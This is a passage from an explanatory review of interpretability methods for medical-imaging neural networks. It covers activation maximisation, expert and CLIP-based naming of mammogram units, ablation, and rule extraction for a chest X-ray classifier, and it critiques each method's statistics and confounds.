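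They trained a separate network on each version to tell slices with a lesion from slices without one. Both networks had five convolutional layers and reached a balanced accuracy above 99%. A third network, trained on the original three-dimensional scans, classified people's sex with a balanced accuracy of 92.2%.

Eitel and colleagues then used activation maximisation, which generates an image that activates a chosen channel as strongly as possible. Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights, this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, starting from random noise. Each step calculates how slightly brightening each pixel would change the channel's activation, then brightens the pixels where this would raise it and darkens those where it would lower it. Eitel and colleagues ran 200 steps.

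For example, suppose a unit subtracts the left pixel from the right one. If both start at 0.5, its activation is 0. With steps of 0.1, the pixels become 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.3 and 0.7, then 0.2 and 0.8. The generated image is an edge that is dark on the left, which is the pattern the unit responds to, and the calculation used no real image.

In a larger network this simple procedure usually produces noise, so researchers add constraints. The image that Eitel and colleagues sought was the x that gives the largest value of

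f(x) − λR(x)

where f is the channel's activation, R is a penalty and λ, set to 10, controls how much the penalty counts. They also tried rotating, shifting, resizing, cropping and smoothing the image during the process.

The generated images became more specific from layer to layer. In the first layer, all three networks produced wavy, zebra-like stripes, though the circle network also produced small dots and the square network short straight patterns. In the second layer, the circle network produced round spots and the square network produced square ones. By the third layer, one image from the square network was full of nearly square rectangles of various sizes, and one from the circle network looked like a honeycomb. These patterns continued in the fourth and fifth layers and became more complicated.

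This is better evidence about shape than a heatmap. The training labels marked only whether a lesion was present, and the same procedure produced rectangles from one network and rounded forms from the other, so the difference must have come from what the networks had learned.

But Eitel and colleagues gave the squares sharp edges and the circles blurred ones, so some of the difference between the networks could reflect sharpness instead of outline. Adding sharp circles and blurred squares would have separated the two effects. Neither network had to tell squares from circles, so a unit in the square network that filled an image with rectangles could have been responding to any straight horizontal or vertical edge, not specifically to squares.

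The images also provide no evidence about place. Eitel and colleagues don't report where in the slices they put the lesions, and the clearest patterns repeat across the whole frame. This repetition is expected when a channel applies the same kernel at every position, because each extra copy of the pattern raises the channel's total output.

### Why the sex classifier stayed unreadable

The images from the sex classifier were blurrier, and Eitel and colleagues couldn't interpret the patterns in its later layers. They suggested that this network still had more to learn, because it had a harder task and far fewer training examples. They cited earlier experiments in which accuracy at classifying sex from brain scans was still improving with 8,000 examples. Some generated images were almost uniform, which they saw as a possible sign that a network had more parameters than it needed.

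The task may be another reason. Anyone viewing the images from the lesion networks knows to look for circles or squares, but differences between male and female brains have no such simple outline. Eitel and colleagues also used scans that software had warped to fit a standard brain, which probably removed many of the differences in overall size and shape that could have given a recognisable picture.

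The network identified sex far more often than chance, so its units must have carried information about it. An unreadable image therefore doesn't show that a unit encodes nothing useful. This is a problem for medical research, since most diseases, like sex, lack a visual sign as distinctive as a planted square. Eitel and colleagues suggested testing the method on disorders that do have a distinctive sign, such as a pattern of shrinkage in the midbrain that radiologists liken to a hummingbird.

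### When a readable image can mislead

Natekar and colleagues generated images from their segmentation networks. They got repeating patterns and noise until they added constraints, which produced distinct shapes. They cautioned that it was still unclear whether those shapes faithfully reflected what the filters detected.

One constraint rewarded images for resembling the average of the training scans, and strengthening it made the generated image more elliptical, like a brain. Someone who saw only the final image might conclude that the filter responds to the brain's outline, even though the constraint produced the ellipse.

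The comparisons by Eitel and colleagues raise the same concern. The team applied different adjustments to one channel in the fifth layer of the square network, without changing its weights. Random cropping gave a strongly magnified, smoother image, resizing tended to sharpen it, and one smoothing filter removed too much detail. The size and sharpness of the shapes in such an image therefore depend partly on the researcher's settings.

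Even a faithful image shows only what activates a unit most. A polysemantic unit might respond to both squares and blood vessels, but the procedure could generate squares every time. The generated image may also be unlike any real scan, and would then help little in explaining the moderate activations that real patients' scans produce. A readable image is best treated as a hypothesis to test on scans with controlled changes.

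### A two-by-two test of place and shape

The planted lesions suggest a more direct experiment. A researcher could take a healthy slice and make four copies, adding a smooth lesion deep in the brain, a ragged one in the same place, a smooth one at the brain's edge and a ragged one at the edge. All four lesions would have the same area, brightness and texture. Because the copies come from the same slice, differences between patients would cancel out. Repeating this with many slices would give a unit's mean activation for each combination, from which three quantities follow:

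effect of place = mean of the two edge activations − mean of the two deep activations

effect of shape = mean of the two smooth activations − mean of the two ragged activations

interaction = (edge smooth − edge ragged) − (deep smooth − deep ragged)

The interaction measures how much the effect of shape differs between the two places. Here are four invented units.

| Unit | Deep, smooth | Deep, ragged | Edge, smooth | Edge, ragged | Effect of place | Effect of shape | Interaction |
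|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Unit A responds to place, unit B to shape, and unit C to both, with each adding to its activation independently. Unit D responds only to smooth lesions at the edge, the combination typical of a meningioma. Its effects of place and shape are both 4, but neither number describes it well, because place matters only for smooth lesions and shape matters only for lesions at the edge.

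A researcher could hardly tell these units apart using an ordinary archive. If the archive contained only deep, ragged gliomas and smooth meningiomas at the edge, the researcher could compare only those two columns. The units' differences would be 6, 6, 7 and 8, so every unit would look equally like a location unit, a shape unit or a meningioma unit.

An interaction between place and shape doesn't prove that a unit recognises a type of tumour. Suppose a unit adds 5 for a lesion at the edge and 5 for a smooth outline, then subtracts 4. Its values would be 1 for deep smooth, −4 for deep ragged, 6 for edge smooth and 1 for edge ragged. The interaction is (6 − 1) − (1 − (−4)) = 0. Most networks replace negative values with zero, which changes the −4 to 0 and the interaction to (6 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 4. The unit still adds the effects of place and shape separately, and values recorded before this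 cut-off would show no interaction.

The lesions would also need careful matching. A lesion of fixed brightness may stand out more against dark fluid at the edge than against the tissue deep in the brain, so a unit that responds to contrast could appear to respond to place. A similar problem affects shape. *MM-NeuroOnco* measures circularity as

C = 4πA/P²

where A is the area of a tumour and P is the length of its outline. A circle scores 1, a square about 0.79, and a tumour below 0.5 counts as irregular. At 0.5, the outline is 41% longer than that of a circle with the same area, so a unit that responds to the total amount of edge could look like a shape unit. A long, smooth ellipse can match a ragged lesion in both area and length of outline, which would make it a useful control.

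Moving the lesion changes its location in the image as well as in the body, so the test would also need the whole-image shift suggested for chest X-rays. Planted lesions also lack some effects of real tumours, such as pushing the surrounding brain aside, so a network trained on patients might respond to them differently. The results could be checked against the exceptional cases in an archive, even if there are only a few. For the deep meningioma in *XMorph*, a unit like A should have a low activation, and a unit like B should have a high one if the tumour's outline is smooth.

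## Mammograms: units named by radiologists and by a vision-language model

The most common way to name a unit is to find the real images that activate it most and describe what they have in common. This is simpler than planting lesions, which lets a researcher control what an image contains. Mammography, X-ray imaging of the breast, suits this approach because radiologists describe their findings in a standard vocabulary, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). It has terms for the outline of a mass, breast density and calcifications, which are specks of calcium that sometimes indicate cancer. Experts chose the names in two studies from 2018, while a model trained on mammograms and written reports chose them in a 2025 study.

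### Names from experts

In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) took four networks already trained on photographs and trained them further to detect cancer in square patches of mammograms. The training labels recorded only whether a patch contained cancer. For each unit they selected, the researchers displayed the patches that activated it most, with the active region highlighted. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors of the paper, then described any pattern they recognised.

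Wu and colleagues compared 134 units with the BI-RADS vocabulary. The experts' names for units included "masses with spiculated edge", "fatty breast texture", "structure close to nipple" and "pectoralis muscle", the chest muscle behind the breast. Some units had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to a mixture of masses and calcifications. The team doesn't report how many units fell into either group. They chose the units partly because all or most of the units' top patches contained cancer, which made cancer-related names more likely.

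Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, trained a ResNet-152 to sort patches into normal, benign and malignant. Its AUC for malignant patches was 0.872. The last convolutional layer had 2,048 units, too many for experts to examine, so the researchers ranked them by influence:

influence of a unit on a decision = largest value in its map × its weight for the class

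They showed a radiologist and a medical physicist the 20 units that were most often influential for each class, 60 in all. Of these, 45 were named by at least one expert. Several names describe shape: "spiculation" (unit 1299), "masses with smooth edges" (unit 1468) and "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins" (unit 1814), where "circumscribed" means sharply defined. Others describe calcifications, such as "benign vascular calcifications" (unit 860).

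The influence formula doesn't measure how much a unit contributes to the class score, because this network averages each map before applying the weights. Suppose two units have 7 × 7 maps and a weight of 1 for "malignant". One outputs 9.8 in a single position and zero elsewhere, so it has an influence of 9.8 but adds only 0.2 to the score. The other outputs 2 everywhere, so it has an influence of 2 and adds 2 to the score. The ranking therefore favours units that respond strongly to something small, such as a calcification, over units that respond moderately to something widespread, such as dense tissue.

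A unit can also add a lot to one class's score without affecting the diagnosis. If it adds 3 to the scores for both "malignant" and "benign", the choice between them doesn't change. Comparing each unit's weights across classes would have revealed such cases.

The 60 units include many of those ranked highest for each image. For malignant decisions, the 20 chosen units filled 75.8% of the places in each image's top eight, compared with 69.8% for benign and 59.3% for normal. But the experts left 15 of the 60 unnamed, so the named units may cover less. Since the researchers didn't choose the 60 at random, the 75% success rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 1,988 units.

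### What the experts saw

A unit counted as named even if only one expert recognised something in it. Both experts could have named the same 45 units, or the radiologist could have named 30 and the physicist a different 15. *DeepMiner* does not report how many units both experts named or how often their names agreed.

People disagree even when they only have to judge a proposed name. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, asked two evaluators whether computer-generated names fitted the ten photographs that most activated each unit. The evaluators gave the same answer ("yes", "maybe" or "no") for 68.4% of the units, and when they differed they rarely gave opposite answers. In a larger test, paid raters gave the computer's names an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave randomly drawn names 2.61. The mammogram studies report no comparable control. Showing the experts some sets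 of randomly chosen patches as well would have measured how often they find a pattern in patches that no unit selected.

The experts also saw only a tiny share of the patches. The test set held a tenth of a collection of 2,500 examinations with four images each, or about 1,000 images. Each patch was a quarter of the image's width, and the window moved by half a patch at a time. This gives seven positions across each image and at least as many down it, or about 49,000 patches in all. The experts saw dozens of patches per unit. If they saw 50, those were the top 0.1%.

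Oikarinen and Weng examined how well names fit images beyond that range. In networks for ordinary photographs, the names tended to fit images from the top 0.1% well, but images sampled from the top 1% and top 5% often showed things only loosely related to the name. Names for colours and other simple patterns continued to fit better than names for objects. A unit named "spiculation" from its top 50 patches might therefore also respond, slightly less strongly, to many smooth masses, much as the monarch butterfly unit responded to thousands of other photographs.

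Even the top patches may be less varied than they look. Because neighbouring patches overlap by half, a small lesion can appear in four of them, and in four more from the second view of the same breast. Unless the researchers removed these near-duplicates, 48 patches could show as few as six lesions.

The collection includes a BI-RADS keyword description of each abnormality, so *DeepMiner* could have run a better test by comparing unit 1299's activation for every mass described as spiculated with its activation for every other mass. An AUC calculated on patients whose images hadn't influenced the name would have measured how well the name fits. Comparing masses of similar size would have controlled for the most obvious confound.

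Names that refer to location may reflect information the networks did not have. The networks received patches without any record of where they came from, but the experts could view the whole mammogram. An expert who saw that a unit's top patches all came from the same area could name it "structure close to nipple", even if the network could not detect their location. The name would still be reasonable if the nipple itself appeared in the patches. Hiding the rest of the mammogram until the experts had chosen a name would have shown which information they relied on.

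### Comparing the names with written reports

*DeepMiner* also used the names to explain individual diagnoses. For each mammogram in a separate tenth of the collection, it listed the most influential units and compared their names with the radiologist's description using the greedy matching score. This measure represents words as vectors, or lists of numbers, which are close together for words used in similar contexts. It pairs each word with the closest word in the other text and averages the similarities. The average score was 0.627 for the single most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight.

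These scores are hard to interpret because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. If "benign" and "malignant" have a similarity of 0.6, then "benign calcification" and "malignant calcification" score (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, although they are opposite diagnoses. Almost any two descriptions of a breast abnormality will also share some vocabulary. *DeepMiner* reports no baseline that matches each patient's units with another patient's report, which would have been useful. If that baseline had also scored about 0.6, the names would carry little information about the individual patient.

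A unit's name can be readable without explaining the network's decision. In one example, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the unit that most influenced this decision was named "calcified vessels", a benign finding. *DeepMiner* suggests that this helps explain the confusion. But a unit that responded only to calcified vessels should not have been a leading reason to classify the mass as malignant. Either the name was too narrow or the network had learned a clinically wrong association, and the names alone don't show which.

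Oikarinen and Weng tried a stricter version of the same idea on photographs. They found the unit that contributed most to each classification, this time using its mean activation, and guessed the image's class from the unit's name alone. The guess was correct for about 10% of the images, which is far better than chance with 1,000 classes but still usually wrong.

### How a vision-language model chooses a name

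Oikarinen and Weng developed their automatic method to avoid relying on experts or outlined images. It uses CLIP, a model with one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on pairs of images and captions moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any phrase fits any image.

The method first compares every probe image with every phrase on a list of concepts. The inner product of the first image's vector, I₁, and the first concept's vector, T₁, is the first entry in a table called the concept-activation matrix. With 1,000 images and 700 concepts, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 700 columns. The method then runs the same images through the network under study and records the mean of each unit's activation map for each image. Finally, it finds the concept whose column in the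 matrix best matches the unit's mean activations.

The matching score converts each row of the matrix into probabilities that add up to 1 across the concepts. It then considers the 100 images that activate the unit most. If p is the probability of a concept for one of these images, the image contributes the factor

1 − w + wp

where the weight w falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have a weight of zero and contribute a factor of 1. Multiplying the factors gives a measure of how well the concept fits the whole set. The score is the logarithm of this product minus the logarithm of its average over all units in the layer.

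The subtraction can change the name. Here is an invented unit with only two top images, both with a weight of 1.

| Concept | Probability, image 1 | Probability, image 2 | Product | Average product in the layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Implant | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Mass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |

The label "calcification" fits both images best, but it also fits the top images of most other units, so the method names this unit "implant" instead. That name describes what sets the unit apart from the others, which may not be what it mainly responds to.

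The method works well on units whose correct names are known. It named 95% of a photograph classifier's output units correctly when it chose from the list of classes and used photographs like those in training. With a different set of probe photographs, it named 46% correctly. That is still impressive, because the second set had no dogs or birds, yet the method identified the breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the species for 22 of 59 bird units. This also means that a name can refer to something that none of the probe images contains.

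Inner units are harder to name. Oikarinen and Weng found that the method sometimes confused a simple pattern with an object that displays it, for example naming a unit "zebra" when it probably responded to stripes. In a mammogram network, a unit that responds to fine lines could likewise be named "spiculated mass". Averaging each map also discards the location of the unit's activity, which Oikarinen and Weng call the method's main limitation compared with earlier work.

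### A labeller that shares its units with the network

Ordinary CLIP was trained on few mammograms, so Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a model for breast imaging in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*. They drew up 763 concepts with radiologists' help. Of the concepts, 369 concern mammography and fall into five groups: breast anatomy, breast locations, findings, interpretations and follow-up. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, nature, objects and colours. The probe images came mainly from VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of 20,000 Vietnamese mammograms.

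Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues (2024) trained the replacement model, described in *Mammo-CLIP*, on 25,355 mammograms with reports from Pittsburgh and on VinDr-Mammo images with synthetic reports. Its image encoder captures a lot of information about mammograms. When they trained only an added layer of weights on diagnostic labels, the AUC was 0.96 for calcifications and 0.86 for masses. But naming units depends on how well the model matches images to words, which it does much less well. When it had to choose between phrases such as "mass" and "no mass" without further training, the AUC was 0.76 for masses and 0.62 for calcifications. When it had to choose among four descriptions of breast density, it was right 15% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models of this kind often handle "no" badly, so the tests for masses and calcifications may understate how well the model separates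 one finding from another. This can't explain the density result, since none of the four descriptions contains a negative.

In the main set-up, Salahuddin and colleagues used Mammo-CLIP to label the units of its own image encoder. This is circular, because the encoder calculates each image vector from the units being named. Suppose the final step is a weighted sum, and an image's match with "calcification" is 0.9 times the activation of one unit plus 0.1 times that of another. Any image that strongly activates the first unit then gets a high score for "calcification", whatever the image shows. If that unit actually responded to the bright lettering on some mammograms, Mammo-CLIP would mistake lettering for calcifications, and the method would repeat the mistake by naming the unit "calcification".

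The names still show which words the model associates with each of its units. The circularity is less direct for earlier layers, because many further steps separate their units from the image vector. But to learn whether a unit responds to actual calcifications, researchers need labels from outside the model, such as radiologists' annotations or labels from a separately trained labeller.

The same arrangement weakens the comparison between networks. Salahuddin and colleagues found that the encoder trained on mammograms captured many more mammography concepts than one trained on photographs, whose last layer was given names such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". But each network was also used to name its own units. In the photograph version, the image encoder was trained on photographs and the text encoder on biomedical writing, apparently without any training that linked the two. Inner products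 between their vectors would then mean very little, and odd names would be likely whatever the units responded to.

A further experiment used ordinary CLIP to label both networks, with photographs of dogs and everyday objects as the probe images. The photograph network captured more concepts of both kinds, including mammography concepts. It can hardly have learned more about breast disease than the network trained on mammograms, so the number of mammography concepts that a network "captures" must depend heavily on the labeller and the probe images.

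The threshold for capturing a concept adds to the difficulty. A concept counts as captured if its matching score reaches the average for the layer. At least one score always reaches the average, so even a network with random weights would capture a concept. When comparing two networks, Salahuddin and colleagues apply the higher of the two averages to both, which penalises a network whose labeller gives lower scores overall.

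### Neurons 451 and 242

Salahuddin and colleagues present two units as examples of specialisation. They tested neuron 451 on 84 mammograms from an American collection, 42 with breast implants and 42 without. Four of the neuron's five best-matching concepts mentioned implants, and four of the five images that activated it most showed implants.

With implants in half of the images, this is weak evidence. The probability that five images drawn at random include at least four with implants is

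(111,930 × 42 + 850,668) / 30,872,016 = 0.18

Here 111,930 × 42 is the number of ways to pick four images with implants and one without, 850,668 is the number of ways to pick five with implants, and 30,872,016 is the number of possible sets of five. So a unit unrelated to implants would do at least this well about 18% of the time. As in the search for lung descriptors, the researchers also had many units from which to pick an example.

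The four concept names aren't independent pieces of evidence either. The text encoder gives similar vectors to phrases that share a word, so if one phrase about implants scores well, the others tend to score well too. One of the four was "peri-implant fluid", which Salahuddin and colleagues say can't be observed on a mammogram.

The matching score normally considers the 100 most activating images, but this set had only 84, so the researchers included all of them. Every unit in the layer then had the same "top" images, and units differed only in how those images were weighted. With the original weights, an image that doesn't fit "implant" at all lowers the score by 6.2 if it ranks first and by 3.5 if it ranks last. The order still matters, but much less than when most images have no weight.

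A better test would use the activations for all 84 images. For a unit unrelated to implants, the AUC would typically fall within about 0.06 of 0.5. A value of 0.9 would be more than six standard deviations above 0.5, too far to be plausibly due to chance even in a layer with thousands of units. The unit might still be responding to any large, smooth, bright area rather than to implants specifically.

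Neuron 242 is more convincing. Salahuddin and colleagues tested it on VinDr-Mammo, and all five of its top images showed multiple calcifications. If one mammogram in five had calcifications, five random images would all show them about three times in 10,000. The true proportion may be higher, since harmless calcifications are common, but even if half of the images showed them, the probability would be about 3%.

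The detailed names are less reliable. All five of the unit's top concepts contained the word "calcification", and a radiologist confirmed three of them: "benign skin calcification", "cluster calcification" and "benign calcification". "Secretory calcification" didn't appear in the images, and nobody can judge "stable calcification" without an earlier mammogram. Salahuddin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be matching the keyword and ignoring the rest of the phrase. The evidence supports naming this unit "calcification", but not a more specific name that gives a type, shape or location.

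### Which shapes and locations appeared

The keyword problem makes it harder to interpret the most interesting result about shape. Salahuddin and colleagues fine-tuned the mammography encoder on separate tasks, including detecting suspicious calcifications, and compared the concepts in its last layer before and after fine-tuning. The table lists the calcification concepts that only one version of the encoder captured.

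| Before training on calcifications | After training on calcifications |
|---|---|
| Suture calcification | Calcifications in a mass |
| Amorphous calcification | Dystrophic calcification |
| Rod-like | Skin calcification |
| | Diffusely scattered punctate calcification |
| | Secretory calcification |
| | Rim-like calcification |
| | Eggshell calcification |

The researchers report counts of four and seven but list only three names for the earlier version. "Rod-like", "rim-like" and "eggshell" describe shape. "Skin calcification" and "calcifications in a mass" describe location in the body, and "diffusely scattered" describes how the specks are spread out.

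Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the network became better at recognising some benign calcifications, perhaps because these can be larger and denser than malignant ones. This is plausible, because rejecting harmless calcifications is part of finding suspicious ones. But the labeller ranked "secretory calcification" among the five best matches for neuron 242, whose top images showed none, so it may not distinguish an eggshell calcification from a rod-like one. If so, a small change in activations could change which calcification phrase it picks, even if the units still respond to the same shapes. Radiologists could check this by comparing the top images for "eggshell calcification" before and after the extra training.

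The results for density also suggest that the concept count depends as much on the labeller as on the network. After further training to grade breast density, the network was 86% accurate, yet it captured slightly fewer density concepts than before. A network that grades density this well must encode it, so the weak point is more likely to be Mammo-CLIP, which did worse than random guessing at matching mammograms to descriptions of density.

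Before any of this extra training, the encoder captured 298 of the 763 concepts. It captured 240 of the 369 mammography concepts and missed 129. After removing near-duplicates of captured terms from the missed concepts, Salahuddin and colleagues counted 54 that were truly missing. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, such as "radial folds" and "silicone", so their absence is expected. Another six involve architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of its normal arrangement, often without a visible mass. This is the clearest gap related to shape. The researchers suggest that the sign is subtle and may be rare in the training data. However, the names that experts gave to units in a ResNet-152 in 2018 included "architectural distortion", so a convolutional network may be able to learn it. The gap could also arise because Mammo-CLIP represents the phrase poorly.

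The encoder appears to have represented location well, since it captured more of the breast-location concepts than it missed. However, the concepts were labelled by Mammo-CLIP, which may not identify location reliably. In the supplement to *Mammo-CLIP*, the synthetic reports combine a finding with a position, a side and a depth, such as a suspicious mass in the lower inner right breast at posterior depth. Ghosh and colleagues inserted each patient's findings into a randomly selected template, and it isn't clear that the position in the template always matched the real one. If it didn't, the model would have learned location words from sentences that didn't match the image. Some templates also describe a mass as "new", which can't be determined from a single mammogram.

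A unit can also match some location words for the wrong reason. Left and right breasts usually appear as mirror images, with the chest wall on opposite sides of the frame, so a unit that responds to a bright band along one edge could be named "left" without encoding anything about a lesion.

Radiologists drew boxes around the findings in VinDr-Mammo, so the dataset can be used to test the location names. Ghosh and colleagues used these boxes to test a different way of linking units to words. They trained a small network to weight the channels of Mammo-CLIP's image encoder by how well each matched sentences about a finding, then combined the weighted maps into a heat map. They counted a predicted box as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box exceeded 0.25. Average precision, which rewards finding the real boxes without adding false ones, was 0.45 for masses and 0.25 for calcifications.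 Requiring an IoU of 0.5 lowered these to 0.37 and 0.17. The scores are modest and apply to combinations of channels, but they do measure how well the words match places in the image. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) looks for concepts in the same encoder using the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than naming the original units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features.

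The boxes would allow a similar test of a single unit named "upper outer breast". A researcher could compare its activation for masses in that quarter of the breast, masses of similar size and outline elsewhere, and mammograms with no mass. If the unit was equally active in all three groups, it would be responding to something present in every breast, and the name would be wrong. If it was active only for masses in the upper outer quarter, it would be responding to the combination of a mass and its location, like the brain-tumour unit that responded only to smooth lesions at the edge.

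## Silencing groups of units to test what they do

A unit correctly named "calcification" may still contribute nothing to the diagnosis. Silencing the unit (ablation) can test whether it does. Researchers often silence whole groups, as Islam and colleagues did with position channels, because many units may have similar functions.

### How to run an ablation

The researcher first chooses a group of units to silence, such as the 40 units in a lung-nodule classifier that best separate spiculated nodules from smooth ones. The researcher should choose the units using one set of images and measure the damage on another. For example, *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) ranks channels for each finding on one set of CT scans and evaluates them on 1,564 others.

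The experimenter next chooses a value to replace each unit's output. The simplest is zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers the unit's mean output over many inputs, its output for another input drawn at random (resample ablation), and the constant that least harms the network's performance (optimal ablation).

The researcher then measures how much accuracy falls overall and for each class or property, and repeats the test with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Suppose that silencing 40 "shape" units lowers accuracy on 1,000 nodules by 6 percentage points, while silencing each of 19 random groups lowers it by 1 to 7 points, with three of them reaching 6 or more. Four of the 20 groups then lower accuracy by at least 6 points, so a group chosen at random would have about a one in five chance of doing the same, and the overall drop is no evidence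 that the "shape" units are special.

Separating the nodules by outline can change the picture.

| Group silenced | Extra errors, 250 spiculated nodules | Extra errors, 750 smooth nodules | Overall drop | Drop, spiculated | Drop, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shape" units | 45 | 15 | 6 points | 18 points | 2 points |
| Most damaging random group | 20 | 50 | 7 points | 8 points | 6.7 points |

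Silencing the "shape" group does 16 points more damage to spiculated nodules than to smooth ones, while the random group's gap is 1.3 points. If none of the 19 random groups has a gap as large as 16 points, the probability of getting one that large by chance is 1 in 20, the lowest value 19 groups can give. Using 999 groups could lower it to 1 in 1,000.

Even this result could arise because silencing the group lowers every nodule's score for "malignant". Most spiculated nodules are malignant, so accuracy would fall most for them. Comparing spiculated and smooth nodules that are all malignant and similar in size would deal with this. Reporting the AUC also helps, because it doesn't change when every score falls by the same amount.

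### Turning a layer into rules

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, combined ablation with an attempt to translate a chest X-ray classifier into rules that a doctor could read and edit. They trained a VGG-16 to distinguish X-rays showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from healthy ones, using 400 training and 80 validation images, with equal numbers of each class. They then studied the last convolutional layer's 512 channels, which they call kernels.

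The rule-extraction method, ERIC, first sums the absolute values in each channel's map. The channel counts as "on" for an image if this sum exceeds its average over the training images, and "off" otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's answer from the on-off pattern. Each path through the tree is a rule with at most three conditions.

The first tree used only five channels. It identified 93.0% of the effusions and 96.0% of the healthy images, compared with 95.0% and 97.5% for the network. Its fidelity, the share of images on which the tree and the network agreed, was 98.2%.

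To interpret the channels, the team trained a separate model to find nine anatomical regions. They named a channel after a region if its active area overlapped that region with an IoU above 0.5 in more than 70% of the training images. This is far stricter than Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04, but a channel tied to a fixed part of the frame could still meet it. A doctor can learn from the name where the channel is active, but not what it responds to there.

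In the first tree, channel ET matched the upper mediastinum (the area between the lungs, above the heart), QN matched the heart, EV and OT matched the right collarbone, and PA matched nothing. One "experienced medical professional" found no meaningful link between effusion and PA, EV or OT, but considered links to QT and AE plausible. QT and AE matched the left and right hilum, where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. Four branches of the revised tree appear below, with a dash where the rule does not use a channel.

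| ET (upper mediastinum) | QN (heart) | QT (left hilum) | AE (right hilum) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | – | – | healthy |
| off | – | on | on | healthy |
| off | – | off | – | effusion |
| off | – | on | off | effusion |

The revised tree identified 93.0% of effusions and 96.5% of healthy images, with a fidelity of 97.0%. Replacing QN with OD, another heart channel, gave 92.0%, 97.0% and 96.8%.

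Ngan and colleagues think this makes the explanation more clinically relevant with almost no loss of faithfulness. However, editing the tree doesn't change the network. If trees built from collarbone channels and from hilum channels both agree with the network at least 97% of the time, we can't tell from agreement which channels the network relies on. The first tree was in fact slightly more faithful.

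The collarbones may also matter because, as Ngan and colleagues point out, they can indicate how the patient was positioned. Very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed, so a network could use position as a sign of disease. Deleting the collarbone channels from the explanation would then hide a cue that the explanation should show doctors.

### The matches were with texture

To describe what the channels respond to within their regions, Ngan and colleagues compared each channel's summed output with software measurements of the same region. The outputs of QN and OD rose as joint entropy fell. Joint entropy measures how much the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies, so these channels respond more strongly when the area around the heart looks uniform. ET's output followed a measure of how much brightness varies, and those of QT and AE followed a measure of unevenness in grey levels. All the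 matches they present concern texture or brightness, not shape.

One of the researchers' clinical explanations does involve an outline. They link QN to what radiologists call the silhouette sign, in which fluid hides the border of the heart. But fluid also makes the region whiter and more uniform. Both changes lower joint entropy, so the match can't show whether QN responds to the lost border or to the whiteness.

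The correlations may also be by-products of the diagnosis, because any channel that separates effusions from healthy images will correlate with any texture measurement that differs between them. Calculating the correlations separately within each class would show whether they persist when the diagnosis is the same.

### What happened when Ngan and colleagues muted channels

An overlapping team had earlier found that the effusion classifier kept its accuracy when up to 70% of the layer's channels, chosen at random, were set to zero. Ngan and colleagues instead muted channels by anatomical label. They call these tests "permutation evaluations", but they left different combinations of groups active and didn't shuffle a channel's values between images.

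| Channels left active | Share of the layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 96.2% |
| Those matching any of the nine regions | 19% | 94.3% |
| Those matching no region | 81% | 93.0% |
| Random channels matching no region | up to 19% | about 78% at best |
| Heart, upper mediastinum and both hila | at most 11% | 92.0% |
| Collarbones and costophrenic angles | not stated | 54.8% |

Muting every channel without a region lowered performance by 1.9 points, and muting every channel with one lowered it by 3.2 points. The network therefore performed almost as well with either group alone as with both. Ngan and colleagues acknowledge that the channels they call uninterpretable still hold relevant information.

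The anatomical channels did much better than an equal number of random ones from the rest of the layer. But channels were labelled anatomical only if they were active over much of a region in most images, and many of the others may rarely be active. A fairer control would use random channels with equally large outputs. The team also trained the network with a method that ties each class to a few strongly active channels, so ordinary training might spread the information across more channels.

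In another test, they muted all the channels without a region together with those of one region. Accuracy fell at least 4.5 points below the original when that region was the heart, the upper mediastinum or either hilum. Muting the channels without a region accounts for 1.9 of those points, so muting the region's own channels accounts for at least 2.6. The team doesn't report the effect of muting an equally large random sample of the remaining channels instead.

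The channels for both costophrenic angles and both collarbones gave an accuracy of only 54.8%, close to guessing. This is surprising because fluid collects in the costophrenic angles, where the diaphragm meets the ribs, when a patient is upright, so radiologists look there for an effusion. The classifier may not have used this sign, or the labelling may have missed the relevant channels, since the angles are small and the model that located them often did so poorly. It's also possible that, with most of the layer at zero, the network gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis, which would produce an accuracy near 50% even if its scores still ranked patients well. The AUC would have distinguished this last possibility from a real loss of information.

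The tests also seem to have used the training images. With 40 validation images per class, sensitivity can change only in steps of 2.5 points, so the trees' 93.0% can't have come from the validation images. It fits 186 of the 200 training images with effusions. The muting results of 92.0% and 54.8% likewise fit the 400 training images but not the 80 validation images. The network may depend on each group to a different degree when it diagnoses new patients.

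### Redundancy can hide a real role

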